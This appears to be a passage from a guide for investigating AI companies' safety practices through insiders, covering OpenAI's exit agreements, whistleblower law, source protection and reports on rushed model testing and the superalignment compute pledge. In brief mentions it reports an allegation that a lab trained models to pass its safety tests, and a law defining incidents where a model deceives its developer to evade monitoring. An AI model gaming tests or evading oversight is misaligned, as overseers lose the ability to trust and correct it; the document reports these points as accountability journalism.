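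They found a long series of smaller incidents, with no single decisive one. Some were trivial. Colleagues recalled that Altman claimed to be a champion table-tennis player and then turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said he was probably joking. In the incident most relevant to safety practices, in late 2022, Altman allegedly told the board that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, then a board member, asked for the documentation and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features, according to Farrow's account in IBTimes UK. An outside investigator would want to make the same check, but Toner could make it only because she was on the board.

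A pattern is harder to judge than one well-documented event. A hundred interviews about any chief executive's honesty would produce some unflattering stories, and nobody has conducted as many about Altman's competitors. Farrow says he has never covered anyone who drew this complaint so often. His experience is some evidence, but readers can't check it as they could a date or a document.

The people and companies involved disputed several points.

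| What the article reported | Basis given | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders considered a plan to have world powers bid for advanced AI | Critics inside the company, some of whom threatened to quit | OpenAI: one of many ideas, and it came to nothing |
| The minutes listed a board member as abstaining on the for-profit conversion, though that person seemingly wanted to vote against | Not given in Farrow's interview | OpenAI disputes it |
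| Later board members did not all hear the results of an inquiry into Altman's firing | A person with direct knowledge | Altman: he believed they all had |
| OpenAI's deal with Amazon could conflict with Microsoft's exclusive rights | Microsoft executives | OpenAI: the deal breaks no contract |
| Altman left Y Combinator, a start-up investor he once ran, because partners mistrusted him | Several founders and partners, and records from the time | Altman: nobody fired him, and he didn't resist leaving |

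The magazine often put such replies in brackets after the claim, where a hurried reader can miss them. Altman also said he did not recall some of the events, and an investigator who summarises the article should distinguish this from a denial.

The law firm WilmerHale conducted the inquiry in the third row. The Decoder reported that two OpenAI directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had cited it in Altman's defence. The firm had drawn on dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents, and the directors said its inquiry showed that safety concerns had not made a change of leadership necessary. WilmerHale had far more access than Farrow and Marantz did. But they reported that the firm gave its findings orally, and OpenAI published only a press release of about 800 words. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the lawyers asked, or whether the evidence supports the directors' summary.

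Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, disputed the last row after publication. The article quoted him as telling colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Graham replied on X that he remembered a narrower exchange. A partner had told him that some partners were unhappy, and he had said that Altman must have been out of touch or lying when he said they were all content. Graham also wrote that he had wanted Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI, not to leave. Daring Fireball correctly notes that Graham did not call Altman trustworthy, but this proves little. Graham and the people who heard him may all be describing the remark honestly. To prevent such disputes, an investigator can ask each witness what was said just before the quotation, then read the exact words to the person quoted before publishing them.

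Altman responded a few days later in a blog post written after someone threw a petrol bomb at his house. He called the article "incendiary". He also said he was not proud of being averse to conflict or of how he had handled his dispute with the earlier board, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. That is a partial admission about his conduct, but it doesn't confirm any particular incident.

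### Government and academic studies

The US State Department commissioned the Gladstone report of March 2024 from Gladstone AI, a private company. Gladstone's staff spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Perrigo's article describes what some of them said. According to the report's summary, one person called their laboratory's approach to safety lax. Another doubted that their employer could contain a very advanced system. Many technical staff privately judged security too weak to stop a skilled attacker from stealing models. An expert with "direct knowledge" of one laboratory believed it was gaming its safety tests by training models to pass them.

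Gladstone named neither the people nor their companies. This protects sources well, especially in a small team where a job title alone would identify someone, but it makes the allegations almost impossible to check. A reader can't tell whether the complaints concern four companies or one, and no company can answer a charge that might be about a competitor. The figure of 200 doesn't help much either, because it includes experts who had never worked at a laboratory. A government commission may give researchers access and reassure nervous staff, but it doesn't make what the staff say more reliable.

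Academic researchers have interviewed a different group, the people whose job is to make AI products more responsible. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found that policies, practices and outcomes at technology companies did not match. Staff struggled to get attention for ethics when product launches took priority, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on. They also took personal risks when they raised problems. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) reported similar complaints about incentives in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. These studies show how a company can adopt a policy sincerely and still not follow it. However, they cover technology companies generally, and staff whose job is to push for more caution are likely to notice obstacles that a product manager would consider normal business.

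A survey could in principle show how common such views are, but a representative sample is hard to get because no frontier developer gives outsiders a staff list. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society, of whom 51 replied. Of those, 98% agreed that laboratories should commission outside audits of their models. The researchers chose people they considered leading experts, so the result doesn't represent laboratory staff as a whole. It also concerns what companies should do, not whether outside testers had enough time with any model.

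About 95% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return in November 2023, according to Katie Couric Media's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman and the Fight Over AI’s Future*. That turnout leaves little room for sampling error. But colleagues could see who had signed, the value of employees' shares was at stake, and the board had not explained its decision. An anonymous vote might have gone the same way by a smaller margin.

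### Who never gets in touch

Employees who agree to talk differ from those who don't, so interviewees can be very unrepresentative of the staff. Suppose a company has 1,000 technical staff, 50 of whom are seriously worried about safety. An investigator writes to everyone, and one in five of the worried staff replies, compared with one in fifty of the rest. That makes 10 worried people and 19 others, so about a third of the interviewees are worried, compared with 5% of the staff. If the investigator then asks each person to suggest a friend, the worried share will probably rise further, because people tend to recommend those who agree with them.

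Harris described his company as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their employers were on a safe path. Talking to such researchers is an excellent way to find out what worried employees know, but it doesn't reliably show how many employees are worried.

Whether interviewees need to be typical of their colleagues depends on the claim. An investigator needs only one or two people who were there to establish the day a tester first got access. But thirty unhappy volunteers can't support a claim like "Most of the safety team thought the tests were inadequate", because they may not be typical of the team. Investigators who have only volunteers should write "three people who worked on the tests said" and add how many others they asked.

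An investigator can reduce selection bias by approaching someone from every relevant team, whether or not anyone suggested them, and by limiting how many interviewees come from one person's referrals. Seeking out people with no obvious complaint, such as a former employee who left on good terms for an unrelated job, also helps. A log of refusals and unanswered messages shows how much of the company the interviews missed.

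Friendship can bias the investigator as well. Gusterson had campaigned against nuclear weapons before he lived among the people who designed them, and he had to learn to take their reasons seriously without adopting them. Farrow told Remnick that he felt "somewhat connected" to Altman and had not come away seeing him as a villain. Long contact probably helped Farrow understand Altman and also made him somewhat gentler. The AI safety world is small enough that investigators may share a house, a former employer or a funder with the people they investigate.

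Financial interests are easier to disclose. Remnick told listeners that Condé Nast, which owns The New Yorker, has a deal with OpenAI, and Farrow told The Verge that he belongs to a class of authors suing Anthropic over the use of their books. Neither interest obviously shaped the article, but readers who know about both can look for signs of influence. An investigator should also have someone with no ties to the company compare the interview notes with the draft and mark any source who was treated more leniently than the others.

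## Protecting sources and the investigator

Employees who help an outside investigator take most of the risk. The investigator may face a legal bill, but an employee can lose a job, shares worth more than a house, and the goodwill of the few other companies that do similar work. An investigator who knows which agreements a source has signed and what the law protects can reduce that risk.

### What a source can lose

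Almost everyone at a frontier developer signs a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to pass on what they learn at work. A non-disparagement agreement can forbid even criticism based on already public facts. Someone who hands over technical documents may also face a trade secrets lawsuit.

OpenAI dismissed a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He later said he had sent a brainstorming document on safety and security to three outside researchers for feedback, after removing what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised internally did not lead to his departure. Whichever account is right, an investigator might ask a source to share a document in the same way.

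Some of the pressure on critics is informal. Beth Barnes of METR, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that a company can become less keen to collaborate on research, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly, or make life harder for a critic's friends who still work there. She thought these pressures and ordinary confidentiality agreements discouraged criticism more than non-disparagement clauses did.

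AIWI has also published the cases of six whistleblowers from AI companies and other technology firms who gave their names. Three later founded organisations, and one still works for the company he criticised. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000, but remains unemployed. AIWI found that all six cases were followed by some change at the company. However, it chose these cases from more than 70, and people whose complaints achieved nothing are less likely to become well known.

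### OpenAI's exit agreements

On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose the agreement itself. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned.

The secrecy clause helps explain why outsiders took years to find out about the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing it, so he was free to describe it, and he did so on LessWrong. According to AIWI, he put about $2 million at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth. Other former employees gave Piper documents.

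In a second report five days later, Vox described how OpenAI had pressured departing employees. In two cases, the exit documents expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer. After one former employee hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped saying that it could cancel his shares and said instead that he couldn't take part in future sales of them. OpenAI was a private company, so the sales it occasionally organised were the main way for staff to turn shares into money. It could therefore say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, even though exclusion from the sales still threatened a former employee's savings.

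Altman apologised on May 18 and said he had not known about the provision. But Vox obtained incorporation documents from April 2023 that bore his signature and allowed the company to cancel vested shares if a former employee did not sign a release within 60 days. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clause had got there without his knowledge.

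Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 "may have signed", based on an incomplete list of former staff rather than on signed agreements. Three people named in the post as possible signatories later reported that they had never signed, and their names were removed. AIWI repeats the figure as the number OpenAI "had already bound", a firmer claim than the post made.

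OpenAI withdrew most of the terms within a week. It said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI would also not enforce non-solicitation terms, which restrict former staff from recruiting colleagues or clients, according to a memo seen by CNBC.

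Some of the release emails said that OpenAI was "releasing" the person from the clause, while others said only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. Barnes pointed out that her original contract allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, so the legal status of an email was unclear. Another former employee had received a release but still felt bound not to disclose that the agreement existed, and had to ask OpenAI for permission to disclose it.

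This made it hard to tell who was free to speak. When the post appeared, only five people had publicly confirmed their release. The post invited others to do the same, so that continued silence would be more informative. Piper replied in the comments that she was "quite confident" OpenAI had released nearly everyone. About half a dozen former employees she already knew had told her so, as had many others, and she had heard from nobody who had signed after 2019 and was still bound, apart from those with mutual agreements. People who had left earlier did not always get an email but could get a release by asking. Her evidence is better than a count of public statements, since most people have no reason to make a public statement.

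The exception for mutual agreements may be important even though it is small. Piper said it covered Sutskever and probably the former OpenAI staff who lead Anthropic, who are among those who know most about OpenAI's early decisions. A private contract can't stop anyone from testifying when a court orders it, which is one reason lawsuits produce statements that interviews don't.

Ordinary confidentiality duties still bind former staff. Most can now say publicly that they think OpenAI tests its models badly. But revealing that a particular tester got three days with GPT-5.5 may break a contract if that information isn't already public.

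The agreements also raised a question about independence, because some people who signed them went on to evaluate AI companies. Barnes was one of them, though she had sold her OpenAI shares to avoid a conflict of interest and reported that she had been released from her agreement. To check whether a tester is independent, an investigator should ask whether any of its staff have signed an agreement limiting what they may say about the developer.

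Whistleblowers also complained to the SEC that summer, alleging that OpenAI had made staff waive their federal rights to whistleblower compensation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) relied on the whistleblowers' account in a letter to Altman about it on August 1.

### Agreements at other companies

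Anthropic used milder non-disparagement terms. Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that the company had included them in severance agreements by default, though it had never tied them to vested shares. He said that Anthropic was removing the terms, that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

A company may enforce such a clause years after an employee leaves. In March 2025, Meta won an emergency arbitration order that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, who had left in 2017, from promoting a memoir critical of the company. She still testified to a Senate subcommittee the following month. Her book was not about AI testing, but a similar clause could apply to someone who writes about it.

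An investigator can ask each company for a blank copy of its exit agreement. A company with harmless terms loses little by publishing them, so a refusal may suggest that the terms are harsh, though it wouldn't prove it.

### Which disclosures the law protects

No American law gives general protection to an employee who tells a journalist or researcher that an AI company tests its models badly. EU law protects such disclosures in some circumstances.

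| Law | Whom it protects | Subject | Recipient | Journalist or researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | State Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Not covered |
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Suspected violations of law, including SB 53 | Public agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Not covered |
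| EU Whistleblower Directive | Staff, former staff, contractors and others | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2, 2026 | Internal channels and public authorities | Covered only under conditions |
| US securities law | Anyone who reports to the SEC | Possible securities violations | SEC | Not covered |
| US trade secrets law | Individuals who disclose a secret to report a suspected violation | Suspected violations of law | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence | Not covered |
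| US labour law | Most employees who are not supervisors | Pay and working conditions, raised with or for colleagues | Can include the press | Sometimes covered, but rarely for a model's safety |

SB 53 is the most specific to AI, but it is narrow. The Labor Code's *California § 1107* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. It is unclear which jobs make someone "responsible" for these risks, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, as an analysis for the California Assembly notes. This excludes many annotators and contract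 red-teamers.

Suppose an evaluation engineer in San Francisco knows that outside testers had only two days with a model. If the company's published report says they had three weeks, she can report a possible violation of SB 53 to the Attorney General, because the law forbids some false statements about catastrophic risk. If the report doesn't mention testing time, there may be no violation. SB 53 would then protect her only if she were a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a specific and substantial danger. The law would not protect her in either case if she told a reporter instead.

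The largest developers must also run an internal channel where covered employees can report anonymously. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the company must update an employee who reports every month and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, withholding each report from anyone accused in it. Employers must tell staff about their rights in writing every year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An investigator can ask the company for that notice, which should contain no secrets.

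The EU directive covers more people and allows some public disclosures. Someone can go public if they first reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, usually within three months. They can also go public at once if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that reporting to the authorities would be ineffective or expose them to retaliation. Telling a journalist who publishes the information can qualify, but a background conversation with a researcher may not count as public disclosure. Staff can report AI Act breaches anonymously through a tool that the Commission's AI Office opened in November 2025. Google DeepMind's London staff come under British law, which protects disclosures to the press only in narrow circumstances.

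Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would protect employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to regulators, Congress or their employer, and would stop contracts from waiving those rights. It does not cover journalists or outside researchers. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026) described federal proposals as stalled in January 2026, and AIWI still called the bill "proposed" later that year.

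Even a protected employee can lose their job and have to sue afterwards. California's *SB 53* lets an employee who wins recover legal fees, which makes it easier to find a lawyer, but a case may take years.

### How a company looks for a leak

OpenAI reportedly uses its own technology to find leakers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises a February 2026 story in The Information. When an article about the company appears, the security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The system finds files or channels that contain the same information and lists who had access. The story cited only one unnamed person familiar with the matter, which is thin evidence for the details, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. But any company with good access records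 could do something similar, so an investigator should assume that the company will.

Encrypted messages don't stop a company from looking for a source by checking who had access to the facts in a published article. Suppose a story contains three facts. Two hundred employees could open the document containing the first, 90 belonged to the channel where someone mentioned the second, and 30 attended the meeting where the third came up. Perhaps only four people had access to all three. The source may be one of them, or may have heard everything from a colleague, in which case the company will suspect four innocent people.

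### The subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

An investigator's own files can expose a source too. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its legal battle with Musk, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that in early August the company served two subpoenas on Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, one addressed to the organisation and one to him personally.

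According to AIWI, OpenAI's demands included all communications with Musk, information about funding, and deliberations over SB 53. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that OpenAI also wanted his group's communications about the company with journalists, lawmakers and former employees.

Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to find out whether competitors were backing its critics. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he said Encode had sided with Musk early in the case, and that having a sheriff's deputy deliver a subpoena was standard procedure. Possible backing from competitors is a fair reason to ask about money from Musk, but a much weaker reason to ask for a group's contacts with former employees or its discussions of a California bill.

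Calvin said he did not hand over the documents. The case later went to trial, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI obtained the names of former employees from the nonprofits. The subpoenas still caused harm. In *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, Johnston said insurers had refused to cover his group because of news about the subpoena. AIWI describes this as a nonprofit losing its coverage, but Johnston said insurers had turned the group down.

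A nonprofit researcher may have less protection from a subpoena than a reporter does. California has a shield law for journalists, and federal courts there recognise a limited privilege for people who gather information to publish it, but a researcher may have to argue in court that either applies. In one case, Boston College researchers had promised former paramilitaries in Northern Ireland that their recorded interviews would stay secret until they died. American prosecutors, acting on a British request, subpoenaed the tapes in 2011, and the courts eventually ordered the college to hand over parts of the archive.

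### Working rules

A source should consult their own lawyer before disclosing anything, because the investigator's lawyer represents the investigator. AIWI recommends getting legal advice even before raising a concern inside the company, since the order of events can affect which protections apply. It keeps a list of lawyers who work for free, and one of its partners, The Signals Network, also supports whistleblowers. The source should show their employment and exit agreements to the lawyer, not the investigator, because the agreements may be confidential.

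The investigator should promise only what they can deliver. They can't guarantee that nobody will ever find out who the source is, because a court or a careless colleague could expose them. It is more honest to say, "I won't name you voluntarily. If someone demands my records, I'll object, and I'll tell you if the law allows it. A court could still order me to hand them over." Some reporters have gone to jail rather than name a source. An investigator who isn't willing to do that should say so at the start.

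Records that don't exist can't be subpoenaed, so investigators should write down only what they need. Their notes need the facts, the dates and how the source knew them, but seldom a name, a phone number or an account of how the two people met. If investigators have to record a source's identity, they should keep it apart from the notes. They should choose a deletion schedule at the outset and apply it to every interview, including the harmless ones, while keeping enough to defend what they publish. They must stop deleting once a subpoena arrives or a lawsuit looks likely, because destroying evidence can be a crime.

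Documents need more care than conversations. An investigator shouldn't ask a source to take files or search systems they have no reason to use. Both actions leave traces, and an investigator who encourages them may share the legal blame. If a source lawfully has a document and their lawyer agrees, showing it may be safer than sending it. The investigator shouldn't publish the original file, because hidden data or small differences in wording between copies can reveal whose copy it was. They should also avoid pasting it into a chatbot run by the company under investigation.

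Before publishing, the investigator should estimate how many people could have known each fact in the draft, and how many could have known all of them together. If only five people knew that a tester's access ran from a Tuesday afternoon to a Friday morning, the investigator can write "less than a week" to make the same point at lower risk. Getting the dates from a second person, such as the tester, is even better, because the company then has more than one possible source to consider and readers get corroboration. If a fact can't be made safe, the source should decide whether publishing it is worth the risk.

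The same check applies to questions sent to the company for comment, since the company can start looking for the source before anything is published. An investigator can give the company a fair chance to reply by asking, "Did outside testers have less than a week with the final version?" If the question quotes an internal message, the company's security team can search for the quoted words.

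## Checking an insider's account

An honest insider can still be wrong. An engineer who says that outside testers had two days with a model may have heard this secondhand, or may have counted only the days when she was helping them. The five checks below catch many such mistakes. An investigator should run them in order, because the last one alerts the company.

The investigator should first find out whether the insider was present for the events they describe. It helps to ask, without suggesting an answer, for details that a participant would remember and others can confirm, such as what went wrong on the first day. The investigator also needs proof that the insider worked where they say they did.

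The next check is whether a document exists. A colleague who recognises the format can help show that an email is genuine, and the rest of the exchange can show whether someone took it out of context. Even a genuine email promising a tester access on Monday doesn't show that the login worked that day.

A second source helps if they learned of the event in a different way from the first. The investigator should ask each person how they know, trace the account back to someone who saw the event, and avoid telling one source what another has said. Two people who attended the same meeting can confirm what a manager said there, but not that the manager was right.

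The account should also fit the public record, including launch dates, system cards and testers' own reports. A mismatch is a reason to ask the source about it rather than reject the account, since the official page may be wrong. A match is limited evidence, because anyone could have built the account from the same documents. A detail is much better evidence if it becomes public only after the source has given it.

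Finally, the investigator asks the company.

### How much each source adds

A small calculation shows why independence matters so much. Suppose an investigator starts 30% confident that outside testers had less than a week, which is odds of 3 to 7. Suppose also that each source is three times as likely to report this if it is true as if it is false, for instance with a 60% chance if true and a 20% chance if false. Each independent source that reports it then triples the odds.

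| Evidence | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 3 to 7 | 30% |
| One source | 9 to 7 | 56% |
| Three people repeating one rumour | 9 to 7 | 56% |
| Two independent sources | 27 to 7 | 79% |
| Three independent sources | 81 to 7 | 92% |

Three people who heard the same rumour count as one source, because the second and third would have repeated it whether or not it was true. Most real cases fall between this and fully independent accounts, since colleagues see some things for themselves and also talk to each other.

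The numbers in a real investigation would be guesses. Nobody has recorded how often AI company staff say that testing was rushed when it wasn't, and the rate must vary with the person and the claim. The result also depends heavily on the guesses. If each source is only one and a half times as likely to report a claim when it is true as when it is false, three independent sources raise belief from 30% to 59%. Starting at 10% instead of 30% would lower the 92% to 75%.

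The way an investigator finds sources also affects the calculation. If a company has 1,000 employees and each has a 1% chance of wrongly believing that the tests were rushed, about ten people will say so in good faith. An investigator who hears only from those ten has learned very little. The calculation can still help an investigator decide what to do next, since finding out whether two existing sources talked to each other may be more useful than finding a fourth.

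### The report on testing time

In April 2025, eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. If they were fully independent, the same arithmetic would raise a reader's confidence from 30% to over 99.9%, which is far too high because people who work on the same tests talk to each other. AIWI describes the eight as familiar with OpenAI's testing process and says that one of them had tested o3, but doesn't say how the other seven knew.

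Some of the report's claims have better support than others. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the claims and OpenAI's reply.

| Claim | Evidence elsewhere | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 had six months of testing, but o3's testers had days | METR had one week with GPT-4.5 and 15 days with o3 and o4-mini | Automation has made testing more efficient |
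| Testers worked on checkpoints, not the final model | OpenAI's own documents confirm this for METR | The checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models |
| OpenAI had tested only older models after fine-tuning them for dangerous tasks | The safety report for o3-mini gives such a result only for GPT-4o | No standard requires such tests, and OpenAI is open about its methods |
| OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with competitors | None that is direct | None reported on this point |

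The best corroboration came out about six weeks before the Financial Times story, so it can't have been based on the story. In February 2025, METR wrote that it had received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the release, citing OpenAI's own system card. It also doesn't matter whether someone at METR was among the eight, because OpenAI had published the same fact.

METR said afterwards only that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time. OpenAI (2024) states in the system card that METR's work on earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini "spanned 15 days". (The year on the web page is wrong, since the models came out in April 2025.) Fifteen days is much less than six months, but most readers of "just days" would probably have imagined something shorter. The figure covers both models and measures the work from start to finish, which may be longer than METR had working access.

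The American and British government institutes, Apollo Research and a security firm called Pattern Labs also tested the models, but the card doesn't state how long they had. OpenAI writes that outside assessors received final launch candidates as well as early checkpoints, but its account of METR's work mentions only early checkpoints.

OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times was more an explanation than a denial. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automated tests can do in an afternoon what once took a team weeks, so the number of days is a poor measure of how much testing took place, although someone still has to think of the tests. According to AIWI's summary, testers said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into an earlier six-month testing period. If that is right, it is the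 strongest evidence that a few days are too few. However, it comes from the same group of sources, and OpenAI could weaken it by showing that automated tests now find such capabilities quickly.

OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, while a former technical employee called testing them bad practice. Both may be right, since a small late change usually makes little difference, but only testing the final model can confirm that. OpenAI continued to give outsiders early versions. In a later account of its external testing, it says it gives testers access to early checkpoints and to models with fewer safeguards.

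The claim about motive is the weakest, because a tester knows when their access began but seldom knows why executives chose a launch date. Windows Central nevertheless called the change a "blatant attempt" to keep OpenAI's lead. The Decoder used milder wording, reporting that sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace.

In 2024, three people told reporters that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressed to hurry through a new testing protocol so that GPT-4o could launch in May, according to the Sun Journal. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. This earlier story makes the Financial Times report more believable, but the three people may also be among that report's eight sources.

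There is good evidence for checking the claim that independent experts had enough time and access to test a model before its release, but only for one tester and two releases. METR had a week with an earlier version of GPT-4.5, and 15 days with earlier versions of o3 and o4-mini. An investigator can fairly say that METR's work doesn't support the claim for either release, because METR tested versions the public never got and described its time with o3 as short. More days alone would not have been enough. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of METR's o3 report that outsiders can give only limited assurances about safety by testing a model's capabilities after training. This evidence doesn't show how long the other testers had, or what happened with GPT-5.5 a year later.

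### The pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means the use of specialised chips to train and run models. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned.

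Within days of those resignations, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to 20%. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it got far less in the company's quarterly budgets, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn.

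Leike, who had co-led the team, supported part of this under his own name. When he resigned, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", but he gave no percentage.

A commenter in a 2024 online discussion of AI Lab Watch gave the opposite account, recalling that OpenAI employees outside the team complained that the team had too much compute and they had too little. The commenter also found that people on the team saw its compute as a strategic asset and wanted to be ready to use it for automated safety research.

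This is second-hand evidence from one person and gives no dates or amounts, so it would be a poor reason to reject what Kahn's sources told him. OpenAI's promise was so vague that both accounts could be honest.

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to count the 20%. The source gave three possible readings. To compare them, suppose OpenAI had secured a total of 100 units of compute a year by July 2023.

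| Reading | Team's share in the first year | If the team got 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year for four years | 20 units | Clear breach |
| 5% a year for four years | 5 units | Behind schedule, though OpenAI could catch up |
| 1% or 2% a year at first, most of it in the fourth year | 1 or 2 units | No breach yet |

A team member who expected 20 units would feel cheated with 2. A colleague who expected most of the compute in the fourth year might see 2 units as a normal start, and getting "ready" to use the compute would make sense. An engineer on another team might envy both. Companies use much of their compute to serve customers and train the next big model. If those uses took three-quarters of the total, 2% of the total would be 8% of the remainder, which is a lot for about 25 people.

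The figure for what the team received is also hard to interpret. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker's 2026 investigation put it at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. If that means a share of OpenAI's total in 2024, and the total had tripled to 300 units by then, 2% would be 6 units. That is more than the first-year share under the second reading, but still far below 20. The figure also may not be independent of Kahn's report, because he doesn't name his sources and the magazine may have spoken to some of the same people.

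OpenAI promised to dedicate the compute "to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could count work by other groups. It also promised a share of only the compute it had already secured. A participant in the AI Lab Watch discussion pointed out that this could be quite little by 2027, since AI companies' use of compute grows so fast. If OpenAI's total tripled every year, an amount equal to 20% of the total in July 2023 would be about 7% a year later and under 1% by July 2026.

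Many readers never saw these limits. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported the wording correctly but also quoted a tweet by Leike, "20% of compute is not a small amount", that left out "secured to date". The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it had not yet bought. Tech Brew wrote that OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its computing power to the team. An investigator who began with any of these paraphrases might accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise it had not made.

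Kahn's sources also disagreed about the compute shortage. Five said that it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while another said it had affected the team from the beginning. Both accounts could be true if compute was scarce from the start and later became scarcer. An investigator should ask for the quarterly budgets and the refused requests, which would show whether that happened, before looking for another source.

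The evidence is strong enough to say that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, because all of Kahn's sources agreed on that and OpenAI didn't dispute it. Whether OpenAI broke its pledge depends on how the pledge is read. The third reading is hard to defend as what the public was meant to understand, because the announcement led with the 20% and OpenAI could have explained what it meant. Still, the four years don't end until July 2027, so an investigator can ask OpenAI how much it has spent on the problem so far and which teams' work it counts.

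### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns about the risks their employers were creating.

The journalist Casey Newton sympathised with the OpenAI whistleblowers but thought their letter lacked substance. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, he warned that anyone hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed. The New York Times had interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's organisers, but Newton found only one specific complaint from him in the article. According to Newton's summary, some staff believed Microsoft had put an inadequately tested version of GPT-4 into Bing. Microsoft denied this.

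The signatories' explanation is credible. Vox had revealed OpenAI's exit agreements the month before, and ordinary confidentiality duties applied even to Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign an exit agreement. But a confidentiality agreement would make a letter vague whether or not the information withheld was alarming. Readers could reasonably conclude that some employees felt unable to speak, but not that OpenAI had skipped a particular test.

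Newton also complained that people who sign such letters don't connect their fears to their companies' products and decisions, and have little to say about what safe development would look like. Confidentiality is a weaker answer to this complaint, because a former employee can usually describe the testing they think a company ought to do without revealing what it does. They can also point to a published promise and suggest a question for the company to answer, such as "How many days did each outside tester have with the final version?" This gives an investigator somewhere to start without revealing anything confidential.

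Kokotajlo's complaint about Bing later gained support. He had said in the New York Times article that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing, believed to contain GPT-4, in India without the approval of OpenAI's safety board. AIWI's summary of Keach Hagey's reporting from March 2025 includes the same claim, and Rosie Campbell's testimony in 2026 supported it. Newton's summary left out the country and the board, the two details that an outsider could most easily have checked. A reporter could have asked Microsoft when users in India first got the model, and OpenAI when the board reviewed it.

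### Giving the company a chance to reply

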